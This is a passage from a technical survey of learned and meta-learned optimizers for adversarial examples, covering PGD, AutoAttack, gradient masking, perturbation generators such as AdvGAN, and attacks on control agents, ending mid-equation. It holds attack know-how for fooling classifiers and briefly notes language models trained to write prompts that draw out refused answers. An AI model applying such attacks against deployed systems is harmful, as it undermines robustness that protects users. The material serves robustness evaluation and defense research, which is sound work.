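# Learned and meta-learned optimizers for generating adversarial examples

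## Hand-designed attacks and what can be learned in their place

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the best-studied case, an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier mislabels the photograph. An attacker targeting a language model writes text, such as a prompt that draws out an answer the developers trained the model to refuse. Researchers use adversarial examples to measure how robust a model is and to train more robust ones. They call the algorithms that generate these examples attacks.

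Most attacks are hand-designed, with people choosing the update rule, the loss and the schedule. Since about 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks to supply some part of the attack that people used to design. The value of these learned attacks depends on whether they work on defenses not used in their training and whether they find failures that hand-designed attacks miss.

### The threat model and projected gradient descent

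A threat model fixes what the attacker may change and what the attacker has access to. Take a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and its correct label $y$. In the usual threat model for images the attacker may submit any image $x'$ in the ball

$$\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

that is, any image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. The attack succeeds if any image in the ball gets a wrong label. "Right or wrong" has no slope to follow, though, so attackers maximize a smoother stand-in:

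$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y).$$

The usual choice for $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to the image. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, and each submission counts as one query.

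The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the center of the field. It repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. The sign function discards the size of that effect, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. This is the direction of steepest ascent when the constraint limits the largest change to any single pixel. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves per step, and early work on CIFAR-10 often used a quarter of the budget. The projection $\Pi$ clips the image back into the ball. With a budget of 8 brightness steps and a step size of 2, a pixel that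 starts at 100 and keeps getting a positive sign goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, uses the same procedure with a single step.

It was unclear whether PGD would work, since the loss is a highly irregular function of the image and gradient ascent might get stuck anywhere. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. The runs ended at many points far apart from each other, but with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much better maxima than PGD does. The conjecture also covers a trained update rule that receives the same gradients, so if the conjecture held strictly, training could make the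 attack faster but would find few new failures.

The same paper turned PGD into a defense. Adversarial training chooses the weights $\theta$ of the classifier to solve

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one to approximate the inner maximum, and then makes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. This takes a lot of compute, because every training step includes a whole attack. It is also only as good as that attack, since the classifier never trains on failures the attack does not find. Most of the models that have remained robust in later evaluations were trained with some version of this method.

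### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound. For a few models, there is also a mathematical proof that gives a lower bound. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) evaluated one such model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. Stronger attacks reduced this to 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 percentage points above the true figure, since the proof guarantees 93.32%. Most defenses have no useful lower bound, so nobody can tell how far their measured robust accuracy is from the true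 figure.

An attack can miss a weakness because it optimizes the right loss poorly. Croce and Hein attribute much of this to PGD's fixed step size, with which the loss levels off after a few iterations and further iterations add little. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the iterations. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. After halving, it restarts from the best image so far. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

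The other way to miss a weakness is to follow a loss or gradient that carries no useful information. With cross-entropy, if a classifier gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD cannot make progress. On a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while other attacks lowered it to about 40%. Croce and Hein could repair plain PGD on this model by dividing the classifier's raw output scores, the logits, by a constant, which changes none of its decisions. They also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that is unaffected by such rescaling. It divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

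The averages in that study give a rough idea of whether the optimizer or the loss matters more. Across the 43 models, the best-performing PGD setting with cross-entropy left 54.84% robust accuracy, Auto-PGD with the same loss left 54.00%, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left 48.53%. Better optimization of the same loss therefore lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, while a better loss lowered it by more than five. A few models on which cross-entropy fails badly will have increased the second difference, so it is a poor guide to a typical adversarially trained model. Still, it is a reason to check which loss a learned optimizer was maximizing.

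### Gradient masking

Defenders can produce the uninformative kind of gradient by accident or by design. A defense masks gradients if its gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They sorted the causes into three groups:

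- shattered gradients, where the defense includes an operation that has no derivative, or is numerically unstable;
- stochastic gradients, where the defense randomizes the network or the input, so that one gradient sample misleads;
- vanishing or exploding gradients, where the defense runs the input through a very long chain of computation.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its inventors built a special attack for these discrete inputs, used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding unchanged when computing the classifier's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Robust accuracy fell to 30%. The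 combination was therefore less robust than ordinary adversarial training without the encoding, which reached around 50% at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the attack used in training, which was too weak to give the model hard examples to learn from.

In the original evaluation, adversarial images made on a different model, with no access to the defended one, had cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack did. This was a hint of masking, since more information should never make an attacker weaker. Athalye and colleagues list it among five warning signs. The other four are that a one-step attack beats an iterative one, that an attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success, that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none, and that a larger budget does not raise the success rate. They cautioned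 that the list might not cover every case, but it became common to treat it as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to this use because the five signs do not characterize all cases of obfuscation, so a defense that shows none of them may still owe its robustness to obfuscation.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboards

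Athalye and colleagues broke each defense with an adaptive attack, one that a person builds after studying the finished defense. That takes expertise and time, and two people may do it with different success. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning anything, and combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
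- FAB, a boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the classifier's decision boundary;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradient at all.

The white-box attacks use 100 iterations per run, and Square Attack uses 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. On 49 models from published defenses, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all cases but one. The gap was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and more than thirty in eight. In the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts.

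The results on three CIFAR-10 defenses show why the mixture matters. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the first row and 0.031, which is nearly the same, for the others. The third defense is k-winners-take-all (Xiao et al., 2020).

| Defense | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
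|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On plain adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks agreed to within half a point, and the black-box attack, a random search, did worse, as expected. On k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, and random search beat every gradient-based attack. Someone who ran only one of the four attacks could have reached very different conclusions about that model, depending on which one they chose.

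AutoAttack has since become the default test. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this kind of robustness, uses it as its standard evaluation. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard then held more than 120 defended models, each listed with its AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker with entries labeled 2026, still describes the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as evaluated with AutoAttack, though the models it lists date from 2021 and 2023. Neither RobustBench nor CodeSOTA lists a learned attack as the standard test. On the RobustBench page, the maintainers offer to add a better attack and mention a possible change of standard if one outperforms AutoAttack. The accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, also invites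 adaptive attacks, partly to keep new defenses from being tailored to AutoAttack.

Hand-designed attacks can also still be improved. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switched between losses during a single PGD run and beat the single-loss versions on all 25 models they tried. They break PGD down into four adjustable parts: the optimizer, the step size, the starting point and the loss. People have set each part by trial and error, and no choice is best in every case, so one might prefer to learn the choice from data.

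### Learning to optimize

The technique for doing so came from work on training neural networks. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the update rule of gradient descent with a small recurrent network, meaning a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. For a function $f$ with parameters $\theta$, the update becomes

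$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t, \qquad [g_t, h_{t+1}] = m_\phi(\nabla f(\theta_t), h_t).$$

Here $m_\phi$ is the learned optimizer, $\phi$ are its weights, $h_t$ is its memory and $g_t$ is the step it outputs. Their version applies one small network separately to every coordinate of $\theta$, which keeps the number of weights in $\phi$ small.

To train $\phi$, one lets the optimizer run for $T$ steps and treats the whole run as a single deep network in which the same weights $\phi$ occur at every step. This is called unrolling. The training loss adds up the values that the optimizer reached along the way:

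$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, f(\theta_t)\Big].$$

Backpropagation through the unrolled run then computes how each weight in $\phi$ should change to improve the run. Although the user gets only the final value $f(\theta_T)$, Andrychowicz and colleagues set every $w_t$ to 1. Training on the final value alone would supply a signal only at the last step, which makes learning inefficient. They also ignored how $\phi$ influences later gradients $\nabla f(\theta_t)$, to avoid computing second derivatives, and trained on stretches of 20 steps from runs of 100.

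This becomes an attack if the image replaces $\theta$, the attacker's loss replaces $f$, and the goal is to increase that loss. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) write the update as PGD with the network's output $g_t$ in place of the sign of the gradient. The step size and projection are unchanged.

The original experiments showed that a learned optimizer can fail after a seemingly small change to the network it trains. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one on a small digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units. It outperformed the standard hand-designed optimizers, and still did so when they doubled the number of units, added a second layer, or ran it for 200 steps instead of 100. But when they changed the classifier's activation function, the simple nonlinear function applied to each unit, from a sigmoid to a ReLU, the learned optimizer no longer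 worked well. Hand-designed optimizers can handle this change.

A second idea addresses this problem by training a model to adapt. Meta-learning trains over many tasks so that the result works on new ones or adapts to them quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) keeps ordinary gradient descent as the update rule and learns the starting weights. For each task $i$ in a batch, the method takes a trial step from the shared weights, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$. It then updates the shared weights to reduce the losses after those steps, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$. The outer gradient passes through the inner one, which requires an extra backward pass. The resulting weights may be mediocre on every task, but one or a few gradient steps on a little data from a task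 make them good at it. For attacks, a task can be an image, a model or a defense, and researchers have also applied this inner-and-outer scheme to learned optimizers.

### What a learned attack can replace

Trained networks have taken over five different parts of an attack:

- The whole perturbation. A perturbation generator maps an image to a perturbation in one forward pass, with no iteration at attack time.
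- The update rule. A learned optimizer receives gradient information at each step and outputs the next change to the image.
- The gradient estimate. A black-box attacker has no gradient and must infer one from queries, so a network trained on other models can supply an estimate and save queries.
- The search distribution. Attacks such as Square Attack draw random changes from a distribution that people fixed in advance, and training can shape that distribution.
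- The attack text. A language model trained for the purpose writes the prompts.

These learned components address different failures. A learned update rule is meant to fix poor optimization, but training it to use gradients better doesn't help if the defense returns a gradient of zero. A learned search distribution needs no gradient from the model under attack, so gradient masking does not stop it, but it needs many queries. A perturbation generator needs no gradient once it is trained, but its training normally requires backpropagation through a classifier.

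How much a reported success means also depends on how the test differed from training. The easiest test uses new images on the same classifier the attack was trained on. This is enough for someone who wants to attack one known model many times with little computation. A harder test uses new models with different weights or another architecture but the same kind of defense, such as a larger network that has also gone through adversarial training. The hardest test uses new kinds of defense that work differently from any in training. Evaluators need this test because most of the defenses they will want to evaluate do not exist yet when the attack is trained.

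Researchers often use "unseen defenses" to mean defended models that were not used to train the attack, so the phrase can cover either of the two harder tests. Yang and colleagues observed that an optimizer trained in the plain way carried over to new images and longer runs but not necessarily to new defenses, and they designed their training method to close that gap. They studied only adversarially trained models, on the grounds that these are the most robust, so success there is evidence about new models more than about new kinds of defense. Thermometer encoding would be a different matter, because attackers broke it by changing how they compute the gradient, which happens before any update rule, learned or not, is applied.

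## Networks that output a perturbation in one pass, 2017 to 2026

Some of the earliest learned attacks had no update rule. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g$ that takes an image and returns an adversarial version of it in one forward pass. They froze the target classifier $f$ and backpropagated through it to update the weights of $g$, much as PGD backpropagates through a classifier to update the pixels.

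### Adversarial Transformation Networks

The output can take two forms. In one, the network computes a perturbation and adds it to the image. In the other, which Baluja and Fischer call adversarial autoencoding, it redraws the whole image as faithfully as it can while still fooling the classifier. Both forms aim at a wrong class $t$ chosen in advance, and both minimize

$$\sum_x \beta\, L_2\big(g(x), x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\, r(f(x), t)\big).$$

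The first term keeps the new image close to the old one. The second pulls the classifier's output toward $r(f(x), t)$, an edited copy of its output on the clean image. The edit gives class $t$ a value 1.5 times the largest probability, then rescales the list to sum to 1. For example, if the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is the target, the edited probabilities are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5. The other classes keep their order, which should limit how much of the image has to change. Training needs no correct labels because $r(f(x), t)$ is computed from the classifier's own output.

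The weight $\beta$ penalizes changes to the image, whereas PGD sets a fixed limit on their size. On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained one network for each target digit. At $\beta = 0.01$, the networks produced the target label for 62% to 69% of images, depending on their architecture. At $\beta = 0.001$, the range rose to 89% to 96%, but the digits were visibly more distorted. Because the size of the change has no hard limit, these rates are not directly comparable with those of an attack that has one.

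Both kinds of network were tested on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes) against a strong classifier of the time, with four target classes. The autoencoders succeeded on 57% to 92% of test images. The perturbation networks succeeded on 43% to 86% for three of the classes but almost never made the classifier output the fourth, "volcano". They had mostly learned to add nearly the same pattern to every photograph, which in one network's case included a faint soccer ball in the corner.

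The attack was also much less effective against classifiers it had not trained on. One attack network for MNIST fooled the classifier it had trained on 82.5% of the time and four others between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time. A classifier with the same architecture and different starting weights was no easier to fool than the rest. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the two left out to 34.7% and 64.1%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the transfer as fairly poor but says the method produces more diverse examples than other attacks. Baluja and Fischer tested no defended model and did not run PGD, which Mądry and colleagues published a few months later.

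### Generative Adversarial Perturbations and AdvGAN

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, added the missing budget. They multiply the generator's output by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|G(x)\|_\infty}\right),$$

which shrinks the whole pattern whenever its largest value exceeds $\varepsilon$. They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. At a budget of 10 brightness steps out of 255, it was 80.8% on VGG-16, an older and simpler network, and 98.3% on Inception-v3. Generating a perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds per image.

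Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a generator to produce one universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. At the same budget, this pattern fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images, slightly more than the perturbations tailored to each image. A flexible enough network could output the universal pattern every time and do at least as well, so training probably didn't find the best solution available to the tailored generator. They compared their universal patterns with those from an older iterative method, but did not run PGD or attack defended classifiers.

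AdvGAN, by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}.$$

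- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the classifier assigns the perturbed image to the target class.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x)))$ measures how well the discriminator $D$ separates clean images from perturbed ones. The discriminator maximizes it and the generator minimizes it.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$ penalizes a perturbation only for the part of its length above a chosen bound $c$.

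On MNIST, with a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues had also tried a discriminator, but it made their results worse, so its effect on attack strength seems to depend on the setup. *AdvGAN++* (2019), a successor to AdvGAN, uses the classifier's internal features as its starting input and reports a higher success rate. Baluja and Fischer had already tried adding the activations of one late layer to their network's input, with little effect on the success rate.

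For black-box targets, Xiao and colleagues trained a local copy of the classifier on the target's outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. When the copy was trained only on clean images, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 10% to 13% of the time. Success rose to about 80% when they alternated between updating the generator and updating the copy with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images. The copy has to be accurate on perturbed images because the generator is trained with the copy's gradients at those images.

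AdvGAN was tested against defended models in three ways. In the first test, the attacker did not know about the defense. Xiao and colleagues generated adversarial images against an undefended classifier and tested them on adversarially trained versions of it. On models trained with PGD examples, the attack succeeded 5.6% to 12.6% of the time on MNIST and 21% to 29% of the time on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN outperformed both the fast gradient sign method and an optimization-based attack in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and defense, but the comparison did not include PGD as an attack. An attacker who knew of the defense would have attacked the defended model directly, so the test measures transfer between related models more than the robustness of the defenses.

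For the second test, they trained the generator on the defended model itself, an MNIST classifier that Mądry's group had published. PGD left 93.66% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 93.79% with a loss based on logits. AdvGAN, using the logit loss, left 88.93%. This is better evidence that a generator can find failures PGD misses, and the loss does not explain the gap. But the optimization-based attack also beat PGD, leaving 91.69%, so a different hand-designed search could find some of the failures PGD missed.

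The third test was a public contest in which Mądry's group kept the weights of an MNIST model secret. AdvGAN took first place, although it only reduced the model's accuracy to 92.76%. A copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists a PGD-based entry below it, so the model was also tested against some form of PGD. According to the organizers' page, *mnist challenge*, they closed the black-box contest on October 15, 2017 and then released the secret model. The generator therefore could not have trained on the secret weights, although the group's defense method was public.

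### Amortization and its cost

PGD optimizes the perturbation for each image from scratch. A generator amortizes this work because, once trained, it needs only one forward pass per image. Xiao and colleagues timed a generator at under 0.01 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimization-based attack. Training language models to write attack prompts similarly shifts computation to training.

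A count of gradient evaluations shows when training pays off. One evaluation here means one backward pass through the classifier for one image. PGD with 100 steps on 10,000 images needs

$$100 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

evaluations. Baluja and Fischer trained each ImageNet network for 6,400 steps on batches of 20, which comes to 128,000 evaluations, and applying the network needs none. For 10,000 images the generator therefore costs about an eighth as much. In general, a generator trained for $S$ steps with batch size $B$ breaks even with $K$-step PGD at

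$$N^* = \frac{S \times B}{K} = \frac{6{,}400 \times 20}{100} = 1{,}280 \text{ images}.$$

The saving depends heavily on how many steps PGD takes. With 10 steps, the break-even point moves to 12,800 images, so PGD needs fewer evaluations for the 10,000 in the example. The count also leaves out the computation needed to run and update the generator, as well as failed attempts. Baluja and Fischer searched for good settings with trial runs of 1,600 steps, or 32,000 evaluations each, and 28 such runs would use up the whole saving over 100-step PGD.

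A generator that does not transfer also has to be retrained for each new classifier. Adversarial training changes the classifier at each step, so researchers who use a generator there have to keep training it alongside the classifier.

The count also ignores how good the perturbations are. For any generator that respects the budget,

$$\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x + G_\theta(x)), y\big)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \delta), y\big)\Big].$$

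On the left, one set of weights $\theta$ has to produce perturbations for all images, while on the right each image gets its own best perturbation. The generator also receives no feedback, so it can't correct a perturbation that leaves the label unchanged, whereas PGD can compute a new gradient at that point and continue. Researchers later tried giving such networks the classifier's gradient as an extra input, which again requires a backward pass for every image.

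The inequality allows a generator to beat PGD, because PGD does not reach the right-hand side either. AdvGAN did so on Mądry's public model. A generator's shortfall can also be small. With a budget of 7 on VGG-16, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator had a fooling rate of 66.9%. Two years later, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, reached between 95% and 99% with the same budget and network, still in one pass. Most of the earlier shortfall on this undefended classifier therefore came from how the generator was built and trained.

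### Generators for unknown models

Naseer and colleagues wanted perturbations that would work on models the attacker knows nothing about. They changed the loss so that it depends on how far the classifier's output moves. If $a$ and $a'$ are the logits on the clean and the perturbed image, the generator maximizes the cross-entropy of $a' - a$ where the usual attack would use $a'$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}.$$

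This relativistic loss is high when the score of the correct class $y$ has dropped relative to the other scores. It raised the fooling rate by seven to nine percentage points on classifiers not used to train the generator. For a generator trained against ResNet-152, the rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 66.5% to 75.2%.

They also trained generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used them to perturb ordinary photographs. The success rate of about 99% in the abstract comes from runs that used these training images but kept an ImageNet classifier in the training loop. A stricter test replaced that classifier with ChexNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. With comics as training images and a perturbation budget of 10, the generator fooled VGG-19 on 48.5% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 33.7%, compared with 23.6% and 18.1% for random noise of the same size. Some of the effect carries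 over between domains, but much less than the 99% figure suggests.

The tests on defended models give more direct evidence about unseen defenses. Naseer and colleagues trained their generators only against an undefended Inception-v3, then attacked three models that had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which uses one-step adversarial examples, some of them made on other networks. At a perturbation budget of 16, a generator trained on paintings, with its output slightly blurred, had fooling rates of 85.2%, 83.9% and 75.9%. The best hand-designed transfer attack from the same Inception-v3 had rates of 46.9%, 47.1% and 37.4%.

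Several details weaken this result. The defended models supplied no gradients to the generator, but they influenced which version was reported. With more training, the generator got better at fooling undefended models and worse at fooling defended ones, so Naseer and colleagues stopped training early when targeting defended models. They also used the amount of blur that worked best on adversarially trained models. An attacker facing an unknown defense could not tune the attack this way. The results also depend on the measure. On another set of 5,000 images, at the same budget, the blurred paintings attack raised the three models' error rates by 47.8, 48.2 and 42.9 percentage points, well below the fooling rates. The comparison table lists the same three numbers for both a hand-designed attack and the blurred comics generator, which looks like a copying error, so the paintings result is safer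 to use.

The hand-designed attacks in this comparison also had to work by transfer. The experiment shows that a trained generator's perturbations can transfer better than those of iterative attacks that use the same source model. It does not show whether the generator found failures that a direct attack would miss, because Naseer and colleagues did not run PGD with the defended models' own gradients. Training the generator for undefended targets takes ten passes over about 80,000 paintings, or about 800,000 gradient evaluations, which is as many as 100-step PGD uses on about 8,000 images.

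Later generators transfer better. *NAT: Learning to Attack Neurons for Enhanced Adversarial Transferability* (2025) compared generators on classifiers for bird species, aircraft and cars, which together averaged 90.8% accuracy without an attack. With one query, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator reduced the average to 69.8% and Naseer and colleagues' to 70.7%, so the latter, from 2019, had no advantage. Two more recent methods, BIA and LTP, reduced it to 50.9% and 50.1%, and NAT to 40.9%. NAT's figure fell to 18.0% with 10 queries and 12.4% with 40. Repeated attempts evidently recover much of what a single pass loses, though they give up part of the saving in computation. The comparison covers only generators attacking ordinary classifiers, without unseen defenses or a PGD baseline.

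### Agents that act on images

A generator's speed matters most when the input keeps changing, as when an agent controlling a robot chooses an action for each camera frame. An attacker who perturbs the frames wants to minimize the agent's total reward, which depends on a long chain of actions. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a perturbation generator for this task with black-box access to the agent.

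Since the agent supplies no gradient, SEBA needs a substitute. It trains a "shadow" critic $Q$, a network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a perturbed frame $s'$ onward if it takes action $a$. The generator then minimizes

$$-\log D(s') + \lambda\, Q(s', a),$$

so that the discriminator $D$ takes the frame for a clean one and the critic predicts little reward. Training alternates between updating the critic with the generator fixed and updating the generator and discriminator with the critic fixed. A further network, the world model, predicts the next frames and rewards, which reduces how often the attacker has to run the real environment.

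Huang and colleagues attacked agents on five simulated control tasks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the agents' average reward over ten random seeds, and a lower reward means a stronger attack. SimBA and Square Attack are both hand-designed black-box methods that work by repeated queries.

| Task | No attack | PGD (white-box) | SimBA | Square Attack | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
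| Cheetah Run | 859.3 | 150.7 | 52.2 | 182.9 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944.3 | 342.8 | 68.8 | 752.2 | 35.7 |
| Walker Run | 718.2 | 118.4 | 32.9 | 258.4 | 17.1 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.9 | 232.3 | 2.7 | 870.7 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 849.6 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 652.1 | 1.3 |

PGD ran on the same agents and did clearly worse than SEBA on four of the five tasks. On Hopper Stand, the difference is well within the variation between seeds. SEBA's advantage more likely comes mainly from its objective than from gradient masking, which is a natural suspicion when a black-box attack beats a white-box one on a classifier. PGD perturbs each frame separately, while SEBA's critic estimates reward over the rest of the episode. A hand-designed attack with a better long-run objective might therefore close some of the gap.

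SEBA needed 800,000 queries to the victim agent during training and none during the attack. SimBA used 400 queries per frame, so it would reach the same total after 2,000 frames. Square Attack, at 202 queries per frame, would take almost 4,000. The world model cut SEBA's interactions with the environment from 800,000 to 160,000 but did not change the number of queries to the agent.

Removing the discriminator made the perturbed frames look much less like clean ones, by a standard image-similarity measure, but changed the agent's reward little. Training the critic on clean frames weakened the attack more, raising the agent's reward on Walker Walk from 35.7 to 118.1. Xiao and colleagues had run into the same problem with their local copy of a classifier, because a substitute trained on clean inputs gives poor guidance about perturbed ones.

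The agents in these main experiments had ordinary training with no defense, and SEBA was trained and tested on the same agents, so the results don't show how well it works against unseen defenses. PA-AD, a white-box attack that uses the agent's gradients and itself involves reinforcement learning, lowered the reward more than SEBA did on each of three Atari games. In Pong, the agent scored 21 without an attack, 3 under SEBA and −21 under PA-AD.

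## Attackers trained together with the classifier, 2018 to 2022

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the same network on the same images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes over them with ten-step PGD mean five million separate maximization problems and 50 million gradient evaluations for the attack alone. PGD solves each problem without using anything from the earlier ones. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) point out that these problems are similar. At any moment in training, they share the loss, the architecture and the weights, and differ only in the image and its label. An attacker trained for this purpose therefore only has to work on these problems.

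Training the attacker together with the classifier removes two obstacles to learned optimizers. According to *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a learned optimizer normally needs many training tasks before it generalizes, and backpropagating through a long unrolled run takes too much computation. Adversarial training supplies a new task with every image and every update of the classifier, and its attacks are short. The failure that Andrychowicz and colleagues saw after changing an activation function also matters less, because the classifier keeps the same architecture throughout.

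Because the two networks change together, training may not converge. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with $\min_x \max_y xy$, whose solution is $x = y = 0$. If the variables start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and each follows its own gradient in very small steps, the pair circles the solution without getting closer to it. They use this example to argue against solving the attacker's problem inexactly with hand-designed methods, but it applies equally to two networks trained against each other.

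Joint training goes back at least to *Machine vs Machine* (2017), which set up the defense as a minimax problem between a classifier and an attack network. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a perturbation generator with the classifier and reported robustness similar to, and in some cases better than, that of PGD-based adversarial training.

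### Convolutional attackers

In a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, Jiang and colleagues tried three attackers built from one convolutional network $g$, whose last layer limits the output to the perturbation budget.

- The naive attacker receives only the image and outputs $\delta = g(x)$, like the perturbation generators of Baluja and Fischer.
- The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image.
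- The two-step attacker applies the same network twice, with a fresh gradient the second time.

Written out, the two-step attack is

$$\delta^{(0)} = g\big(x, \nabla_x L(x)\big), \qquad \delta = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^{(0)} + g\big(x + \delta^{(0)}, \nabla_x L(x + \delta^{(0)})\big)\Big),$$

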